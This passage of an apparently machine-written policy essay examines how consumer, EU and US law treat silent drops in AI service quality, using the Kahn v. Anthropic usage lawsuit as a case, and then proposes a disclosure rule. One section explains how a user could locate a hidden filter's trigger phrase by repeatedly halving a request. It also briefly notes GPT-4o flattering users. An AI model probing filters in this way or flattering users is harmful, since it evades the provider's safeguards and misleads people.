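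Customers must also accept the terms in writing, although Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026) notes that the law does not prescribe a particular screen or button. Customers cannot sue under the rule. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. In September the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) listed several new duties of AI companies, but not this one. The omission has no legal effect, but it gives little indication that enforcement is a priority.

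### Deception law needs a claim to test

The FTC can bring a deception case over an AI product without an AI-specific law. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said the software was 53 per cent accurate on general text in independent testing. A vaguer claim, such as "powerful detection", would have given the FTC much less to test.

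Most advertising for AI models makes vague promises. "Our most capable model" can remain true after the model gets worse, as long as the company's other models are even weaker. A claim about a benchmark score can more easily become false, for example if the company adds a hidden instruction that lowers the score but keeps advertising the old one.

Accidental faults are harder to treat as deception than deliberate throttling. The FTC does not have to prove intent, but a company can't disclose a fault it hasn't found. Its legal position gets worse if it keeps selling subscriptions with the same claims after its engineers confirm the problem.

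Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research requests would have made a more interesting case. The launch announcement mentioned only the visible restrictions, so a reasonable customer could have believed there were no others. Anthropic could have answered that the system card disclosed the limit and that the limit affected very few people. The first answer is weak because fine print often doesn't correct a misleading impression. The second is better, since the limit may not have mattered to even a significant minority of Claude's customers.

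State laws matter as much as the FTC because many of them let customers sue. California's false advertising law forbids statements that a company knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. Silence is harder to challenge because a California appeal court held in *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006) that customers can sue over an omission only if it contradicts something the seller said or concerns a fact the seller had a duty to disclose. A customer complaining about an undisclosed drop in quality therefore has to identify an earlier statement that the drop made misleading, or show that the company had a separate duty to disclose it.

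### The lawsuit over "20x more usage"

Karl Kahn, a Claude subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued Anthropic in June 2026 over a numerical claim, on behalf of American Max subscribers. Anthropic had sold two versions of its Max plan as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) relies mainly on emails Anthropic sent in July 2025, when it introduced weekly limits. The emails estimated how long most subscribers could use two of its models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

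| Plan | Monthly price | Sonnet 4, hours a week | Compared with Pro | Opus 4, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17 to $20 | 40 to 80 | – | Not given |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140 to 280 | 3.5 times | 15 to 35 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240 to 480 | 6 times | 24 to 40 |

By these figures, the $200 plan gave less than twice as much usage as the $100 plan. Anthropic had advertised it as a 50 per cent saving, but an hour of Sonnet 4 cost slightly more on it. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so nobody could check the multiples without seeing other people's emails. Anthropic's website showed subscribers what percentage of their weekly allowance they had used, but not how large the allowance was.

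The evidence has weaknesses. The emails gave estimates for most users, not fixed allowances, and Kahn didn't buy a Max plan until January 2026. People on the most expensive plan may also have larger projects, which use up an allowance faster, so the comparison in hours could understate what they received.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that the company argued the subscribers were ignoring what its promises actually said. But Kahn's main complaint is about a ratio, not a fixed amount. Anthropic could halve everyone's allowance and still give Max 20x subscribers twenty times as much as Pro subscribers.

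A better defence would be that the multiple applies to each five-hour session, not the whole week. Kahn says one fully used session took 15 per cent of his weekly allowance, so he could fill about seven sessions a week. If a Pro subscriber could fill 22 sessions, each a twentieth of the size, Kahn would get 20 times as much per session but only about six times as much per week. Whether the advertising was misleading would then depend on which comparison a reasonable buyer had in mind, and somebody paying by the month would probably not think of a five-hour session.

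On 6 November 2026 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed part of the case over Anthropic's Claude Max advertising and let the rest continue, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* quotes Tse calling the advertising "plausibly misleading". *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that key claims about the "5x or 20x" promise survived. A judge generally must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Anthropic deceived anyone.

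Even if Kahn won completely, customers worried about quality would gain little, because Anthropic could provide the promised 20 times more usage while making the service worse.

### What a right to change the service protects

According to Kahn's complaint, Anthropic wrote below the advertised multiples that usage limits applied and that "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion." Many subscription services have a similar clause, and how much it helps the company depends on what the customer is suing over.

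A clause that lets a company change its service most easily defeats a breach-of-contract claim, because the customer agreed to it. But California courts expect a company to use that discretion in good faith, so a company that sold annual subscriptions and then replaced the model with a nearly useless one could not safely rely on the clause. A modest cut in reasoning effort to cope with demand would be much easier to defend.

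The clause helps less against a false advertising claim. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), a federal appeals court held that reasonable shoppers need not check the small print on a box to correct a misleading picture on the front. The same court decided in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023) that small print can settle the meaning of a label that is merely ambiguous. If "20x more usage" clearly means usage over a month, the small print should not protect Anthropic. If the phrase could equally mean usage per session, a clear explanation elsewhere on the website might.

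A company's right to change its service later doesn't excuse advertising that was already false on the day of purchase, which is what Kahn alleges. In most complaints about AI quality, though, the service matched its description when the customer signed up and got worse afterwards. The customer then has to show that the company had already planned the change at sign-up, or that it kept taking renewals while its claims were out of date. The FTC used the renewal argument against AT&T.

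Some customers also aren't covered by the laws that look most helpful. One of Kahn's claims uses California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which protects people who buy something for personal, family or household purposes. Kahn says he bought his plan for such purposes. A programmer who used the same plan at work would have to rely on other laws.

### The European rule on harmful changes

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) deals directly with services that get worse during a subscription. It has applied through national laws since January 2022 and covers consumers who pay with money and, in most cases, those who provide personal data instead. Under Article 19, a company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service in line with the contract only if it meets certain conditions.

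Suppose Clara, in Vienna, subscribes to Claude and uses Claude Code to build a computer game in her spare time. In March 2026 Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium, as it really did, and notifies her in the program.

| Condition in Article 19 | How it applies to Clara |
|---|---|
| The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it | "At our discretion" gives no reason. Growing demand could be a valid one, if the contract mentions it |
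| The change costs her nothing extra | Probably met |
| The company tells her about it clearly | Doubtful, if the message does not explain that answers may get worse |
| If the harm is more than minor, the company tells her reasonably far in advance, in a form she can keep | An email would do, but a message that disappears probably would not |

The directive's preamble accepts changes that adapt a service to "an increased number of users" or meet other important operational needs. An AI company short of computing power could therefore quite easily write a valid clause allowing such changes. Anthropic might also argue that it had to make this change to keep the service working properly, because long reasoning made the program seem frozen. If that were right, Article 19's conditions would not apply.

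If the change harms Clara's use of the service in more than a minor way, she can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The two sides would disagree about whether the harm was minor. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made Claude only slightly less intelligent, but many programmers thought it was much worse. The preamble calls for an objective assessment based on the nature, purpose and normal quality of the service, so neither Clara's annoyance nor Anthropic's description would settle the matter. Average results on short test problems may also be a poor guide to performance on a large project, where one careless step can spoil hours of work.

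Clara loses the right to cancel if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost. Most Claude Code users could switch back to high effort, so Article 19 would probably not have helped them. Pro subscribers using Anthropic's desktop app could not switch back, so they would have had a better case. This exception makes sense for AI services, since being able to switch back is more useful to most customers than a right to cancel.

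The right to end the contract adds little for a monthly subscriber, who can already cancel before the next payment. It matters more to an annual subscriber, who would get a refund for the remaining months. The right to clear information doesn't depend on how serious the harm is. The hidden instruction that shortened Claude's answers in April 2026 may have done only minor damage, but if it counted as a modification under Article 19, consumers in the EU should have been told about it.

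A different part of the directive covers accidental faults. A service must have the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. If it falls short, the company must fix it. If the company doesn't, the customer can claim a price reduction or, if the problem is more than minor, end the contract. When a problem appears during a subscription, the company has to prove that the service met the standard. This helps customers who cannot inspect the model considerably, although there is no agreed measure of normal performance for a chatbot.

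The sums are tiny. If a fault reduces the value of a €20-a-month subscription by a quarter for half a month, the fair reduction is €2.50. Few people would go to court for that, but EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many customers.

A company cannot use its terms to remove these rights. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted in Kahn's complaint, California law applies and users agree to give up claims under the laws of other places. Despite such a clause, an EU consumer could still rely on the directive against a company that sells to customers in the consumer's country.

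### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets an explicit duty on accuracy for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan, but not for ordinary chatbots. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetimes. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also keep technical documentation up to date and monitor the system after selling it.

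Separate duties cover general-purpose models, including those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Under Article 53, developers must document each model and provide the documentation to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.

| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Declare accuracy and keep performance consistent | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
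| Document capabilities and limitations | Developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 for new models, and from 2 August 2027 for older ones |

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules by a year or more. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

If a bank builds a loan-assessment system on Claude, the system's provider will have to declare how accurate the system is and watch for a decline. That gives the provider a reason to demand notice from Anthropic whenever the model changes. A person who asks Claude for help with a spreadsheet has no comparable protection. Article 53 requires the developer to keep its documentation current, but that documentation goes to regulators and other companies, not to subscribers. It also describes only the model, while many of the drops in quality in 2025 and 2026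 came from servers, default settings and hidden instructions, which a developer can change without altering the model.

### The American transparency bill

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2026, would create a national requirement to publish information about the large models that AI products run on. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

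The bill revives a 2023 proposal of the same name, which also failed to pass. The 2023 version would have required the FTC to write disclosure rules and to consider including training data, performance on standard tests, intended purposes and foreseeable limitations. The most relevant item on its list was an overview of past edits to a model, along with the model's version and release date.

A public record of changes to the model would have helped customers in April 2025, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o without announcing it and the model began to flatter people. It would have helped less with Claude Code in 2026, because the three changes that Anthropic blamed were all in the tool around the model. A rule that requires documentation for each model version does not necessarily require companies to tell customers when the service changes.

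### Changes that no duty clearly covers

European consumers have the broadest protection, but the rules still don't cover several common kinds of change. In the table, "American customers" means only those who cannot identify a specific claim that the change made false.

| Change | Why existing duties may not apply |
|---|---|
| A fault makes answers worse for American customers for a few weeks | Connecticut's rule covers limits that a company imposes, and deception law needs a misleading claim or an omission the company had a duty to correct |
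| A company deliberately lowers quality in the middle of an American subscription | A general warning at sign-up may satisfy Connecticut's rule and defeat a contract claim |
| A new model arrives with a hidden limit on some requests | Nothing has changed since its release, so Article 19 may not apply, and normal performance is hard to define |
| A company adds a hidden instruction or sends requests to different servers | Documentation duties concern the model more than the service around it |
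| Answers get worse for a business using the API | The Connecticut rule and the European directive protect consumers |

These rules protect businesses the least, even though a drop in quality can cost them far more than a subscription. Standard service agreements for online software usually promise that the service will be available, not that its answers will be good. An API can meet a promise of 99.9 per cent availability while returning worse code. A large customer may be able to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, but a small firm generally has to accept the standard terms.

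## Designing a disclosure rule for AI output quality

A law that closed the gaps in existing duties would have to specify which changes count, what the company must disclose, to whom and how soon, who checks compliance, which exceptions apply, and what happens if the company doesn't disclose. The older cases offer evidence on each of these questions, though some scholars doubt that mandatory disclosure does much good.

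### Whether mandatory disclosure works

The best-known sceptics of mandated disclosure, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that it usually fails because it works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies supply them properly, and customers read, understand and use them. They cite a study in which about one person in 1,000 looked at the terms on a website before agreeing to them. Those few spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. One software company put an offer of $1,000 in its licence, and nobody claimed it until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

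Disclosure can also do harm. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe research on "report cards" for hospitals and doctors, which found that some became reluctant to treat very sick patients. Lawmakers may also settle for disclosure when a problem needs a stronger rule.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes one. Since the late 1990s, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Restaurants with high grades took in more money, and those with a C took in less. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Customers saw the grade while deciding where to eat and understood it at once.

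Rules that made American hospitals report medical errors did much worse. Experts struggled to agree on what counted as an error, patients seldom chose a hospital by its safety record, and sometimes even the doctors did not know an error had occurred. AI faults are more like medical errors than dirty kitchens because they can be hard to detect. Anthropic's own tests missed the server faults of August 2025.

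For disclosure to improve a product, customers must change what they do and the company must notice and respond. Not every customer has to read the information, though, because third parties can translate it for the others, as *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) points out. Few Claude subscribers would study a log of server changes, but someone like Stella Laurenzo, who analysed thousands of her own sessions, would.

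Companies sometimes respond to disclosure even when customers do not. *Disclosure*, a research review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), reports that calorie counts on menus had little or no effect on what people ordered in most studies. Yet fast-food chains in places that required the counts added more healthy main dishes, although the average dish had no fewer calories. The researchers call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer imagines that the police can hear his victim's heartbeat. An engineer who has to write "this will make some answers worse" in a public log might likewise look harder for an alternative. The researchers wonder, though, whether the effect lasts once companies realise how few people read the disclosures.

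People tend not to notice missing information. Films that studios withheld from critics, for example, did better at first than films that critics had seen and disliked. A voluntary scheme would therefore put little pressure on companies that stayed out of it. Disclosure can also make people behave worse. In experiments, people who relied on an adviser with a conflict of interest did worse when the adviser had disclosed it, apparently because disclosure made advisers feel freer to mislead. Managers might likewise feel freer to lower quality if a contract lets them do so "at our discretion", which is another reason to require specific notices.

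### Which changes should count

Laws often require disclosure of "material" or "substantial" changes and leave the company to decide what those words mean. Apple could have argued in January 2017 that a feature most owners would never notice was not material. For AI services, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes three disclosure triggers that are more concrete.

| Trigger | Example | What the company must do |
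|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new version scores very differently on a fixed set of tests, or refuses many more requests | Evaluate the model again |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of standard questions shift under the same model name | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes a hidden instruction, a filter, the routing or the amount of computing per answer | Publish a log entry within a set time |

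The component trigger is the most useful for customers. The company doesn't have to measure anything to know it has edited a hidden instruction, and many of the changes behind the complaints of 2025 and 2026 were of this type. The other two triggers need numerical thresholds, which companies can game. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company might keep its results steady on the official questions while its model changed in other ways. They suggest rotating the questions or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, much as the EPA began to vary its emissions tests after the Volkswagen scandal.

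A disclosure rule triggered only by a change of model would miss one of the easiest ways to save money, which is to lower the model's reasoning effort. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), which studies companies that resell access to AI models, points out that lowering the effort leaves the model's identity unchanged. It also found that the difference in quality between effort levels is unstable, so a rule triggered only by measured quality might miss the reduction too.

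AI companies could reasonably object that they change their services too often to announce everything. DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months, and hidden instructions and server settings probably change much more often than models do. Messaging every customer about each change would be useless, but a log entry takes little extra work, since engineers need their own record of what they have changed. Eight of the nine AI developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined already publish a log of some kind. Most use it to announce new models and prices, but fewer than half record changes in how existing models behave.

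### What to say, and to whom

A quality score, like a restaurant's hygiene grade, would suit AI output poorly because there is no single measure of a good answer. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when experts have no agreed way of measuring something. A score would also encourage companies to game it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study in which nursing homes protected their ratings by shifting effort from unreported care to reported care.

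The objection is much weaker against a rule that makes companies describe what they changed. "We lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March" is true or false whichever benchmark one prefers. Loewenstein and colleagues stress that information has to be verifiable for this sort of disclosure to work, and a company's internal records can verify a date and a setting. The company could add its own test results from before and after the change. Customers could then see whether Claude had got worse, though they couldn't use the results to compare it with ChatGPT.

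A user whose request has just hit a limit needs a short message attached to the answer, subscribers need to hear about planned reductions, and programmers, journalists and researchers need the full log. None of them can currently count on being told anything. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of the terms of six AI services including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, found that all six promised 30 days' notice of a change to the terms but allowed the company to change the service itself without notice.

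Notifying only affected users also answers much of the complaint that nobody reads notices. If a limit applies to 0.03 per cent of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, someone who sends 100 typical requests a day would see a notice about once a month. OECD's *Enhancing Online Disclosure Effectiveness* warns that businesses sometimes aim for technical compliance instead of informing people, so a rule should require the notice to appear with the answer, not on a settings page.

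### Fixed versions and version records

Businesses that build software on an AI model often want it to stay the same. Some developers offer "pinned" versions, model names that are supposed to refer permanently to one version. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the documentation and contracts of five developers and one hosting company. Four of the six offer pinned versions, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model itself will not change. The promise does not cover Anthropic's servers, routing, safety filters or default settings, so a pinned version would not have protected anyone from the faults of August 2025.

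Facchini also had OpenAI's pinned GPT-4.1 choose how much to invest in an invented start-up, in September 2025 and again a year later, while varying the founder's name and university. Both times the model invested more in founders from elite universities, but the average difference fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. The instructions were identical, so a change in wording did not cause the drop. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but Facchini could not establish whether this was the cause.

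Companies also retire pinned versions. The six companies' stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model range from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of the six in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not explain why it used one. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes, so the notice periods appear only in documentation that the companies can edit.

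Facchini proposes that every answer sent through an API should carry a record of the exact version that produced it. With such a record, the Codex user would not have had to search detailed logs to discover that an older model was answering. The record should also include the reasoning effort and any filter that affected the answer, so that users can detect less obvious changes. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, goes further by labeling each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check later that it is running an identical copy. For closed models, however, outsiders have to trust the label. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one described in its safety report.

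### Timing, checks and remedies

Companies should give advance notice of planned reductions in quality so that customers can first finish important work or look for another supplier. The rule should exempt emergencies from this requirement. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o was encouraging people's impulsive decisions, a compulsory notice period would have prolonged the harm. A company can't disclose a fault it doesn't know about, so the deadline for disclosing faults should start when the company confirms the problem.

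Companies also need to test changes on people who don't know what to expect, and Apple gives this as the reason for its early silence. A fair exception would cover people who had agreed to take part in tests without knowing which version they had, but not every iPhone owner.

Self-reporting alone is a weak check. Volkswagen left its defeat device off the list it had to give regulators. Outsiders exposed Comcast, Apple and Volkswagen, but AI companies' terms can discourage similar work. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to deter it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test a service in good faith, explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

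Earlier cases suggest several remedies, each with a drawback.

| Remedy | Earlier example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Letting customers switch back | Apple's battery setting in iOS 11.3 | Cannot undo a fault |
| Restoring usage allowances | Anthropic's reset in April 2026 | Worth little to someone who has stopped using the service |
| A right to leave with a refund | The EU's Article 19 | Adds little for monthly subscribers |
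| A small cash payment | Comcast's $16 | Too small to deter a large company |
| A fixed penalty for each case | Up to $37,500 per car under the US Clean Air Act | Could ruin a company over an honest mistake |

A penalty for every fault would give companies a reason not to look for faults. A better rule would penalise late or missing notices but not promptly reported faults. Even then, a company could delay its duty to report by testing less, so the rule also has to require tests.

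### Telling users about a limit without explaining how to avoid it

Anthropic hid the Fable 5 limit because people can probe a limit they can see. One compromise is to tell users that a limit applied, and roughly why, without revealing how the company detected their request. Anthropic's visible replacement works much like this. The API gives a category such as "frontier_llm" but doesn't identify the words that triggered the filter.

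Telling users that an answer was weakened, while keeping the method secret, helps honest users a great deal because they learn not to rely on that answer. It is less effective against a determined opponent, who can use the notice as a clue. Suppose a request contains 64 phrases, one of which triggers the filter. The user deletes half of them and tries again. If the notice disappears, the phrase was in the deleted half. Each attempt halves the number of phrases left to check, so six attempts are enough to find it. Real filters are harder to map because they judge the whole request, but keeping the method secret only slows the search.

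Delaying the notice would further slow people trying to evade the filter. If users learned only at midnight whether the filter had blocked anything that day, the same six attempts would take six days. But by then an honest programmer might have built a day's work on a bad answer. It seems better to discourage evasion by charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic now does in some categories, or by suspending accounts that probe repeatedly, though either can hurt people whose requests the filter blocked by mistake.

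In rare cases, such as catching someone who is trying to build a weapon, any notice may still be dangerous. The company could then refuse without explanation, which at least doesn't mislead anyone about the quality of an answer. If it needs to give a deliberately weak answer, it could ask a regulator for confidential approval that expires after a few months. Fable 5's limit would have been a poor candidate for approval because it covered a whole field of research, much of it harmless.

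### A draft rule

The short rule below combines these choices. Its deadlines are illustrative.

1. If a company expects a change to make its service noticeably worse for existing customers in any respect, it must tell them at least seven days ahead what will change and how large it expects the effect to be. Benefits elsewhere do not remove this duty. In an emergency, it may tell them on the day.
2. The company must keep a public log of changes to its models, default settings, hidden instructions, filters and routing, and add each change within a day.
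3. When the company limits a particular request or passes it to a weaker model, it must tell the user with the answer and give a general reason. It need not explain how it detected the request. A regulator may approve a temporary exception.
4. The company must run a fixed set of tests every day on the service its customers actually use, and investigate any marked fall in results or rise in complaints. Within three days of confirming a fault, it must publish the dates, the products and the highest share of requests affected. It must explain the cause within 30 days.
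5. Independent researchers may test the service in good faith and publish the results, whatever the terms of service say. A regulator may inspect the company's records.
6. Customers who should have received a notice and did not can claim a refund for the period affected, and the company pays a penalty for each of them. It pays no penalty for a fault that it reported on time.

The next table applies the rule to five incidents, treating phones and internet connections as services.

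| Incident | What the rule would have required | What happened | Where the rule falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone slowdown | Notice by 16 January 2017, and a message whenever the limit was on | Apple explained the slowdown in December 2017 and added a message in March 2018 | Owners would have had no right to switch the limit off |
| Comcast's resets | Notice a week before they began, and a message each time Comcast cut off an upload | Comcast admitted delaying traffic in October 2007 and the main facts in July 2008 | The person at the other end, often another provider's customer, would have heard nothing |
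| Anthropic's 2025 server faults | A log entry by 30 August for the change that made misrouting common, and a fault notice by 7 September at the latest | Anthropic posted a notice on 9 September and a full explanation on 17 September | No warning during the weeks before Anthropic found the faults |
| Claude Code's lower effort setting | Notice by 25 February 2026, with the expected loss of quality | Anthropic announced the new setting in a message inside the program | Anthropic expected only a slight loss, so its notice might have been falsely reassuring |
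| Fable 5's hidden limit | A notice with every weakened answer from 9 June 2026 | Anthropic described the limit in the system card, then made it visible within two days | Users could not check that they had received every notice |

The rule would have made the biggest difference to iPhone owners, who would have learned about the slowdown eleven months earlier and could have bought a battery instead of a phone. For the server faults, the compulsory notice would have come only two days before the one Anthropic published voluntarily. (The deadline of 7 September assumes that Anthropic confirmed the routing fault no later than 4 September, when it made its first fix.)

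The public log might have helped more in that case. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and a customer who checked the log might have noticed that Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers that day. The log would probably have listed many other changes from the same week, so the matching date would have been only a clue to the cause.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

Daily tests would not reliably catch a fault until it was affecting many people. Suppose that Claude normally completed 80 per cent of test tasks, but only 60 per cent of those sent to the wrong server. In early August 2025, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong server, which would have lowered the overall success rate by 0.16 percentage points. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, detecting that fall would take about a million tasks per version. In the worst hour, 16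 per cent of requests went to the wrong server. The success rate would then have fallen by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 tasks per version would have been enough to detect it.

A company can also misjudge a deliberate change. The hidden instruction that shortened Claude's answers in April 2026 had passed several weeks of testing, so the rule would not have required Anthropic to warn customers in advance. But Anthropic would have had to log the instruction, which would have given programmers whose results got worse that week something specific to investigate.

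The rule also would not force a dishonest company to tell the truth. Comcast denied interfering with traffic while it was doing so, and might have left the resets out of its log. Catching such an omission would still take someone like Topolski with a packet sniffer, or a regulator with access to the company's records. But the case would be easier to win, because it would be enough to show that the company made the change and did not disclose it. Under deception law, a customer has to find a claim that the company's silence made misleading.
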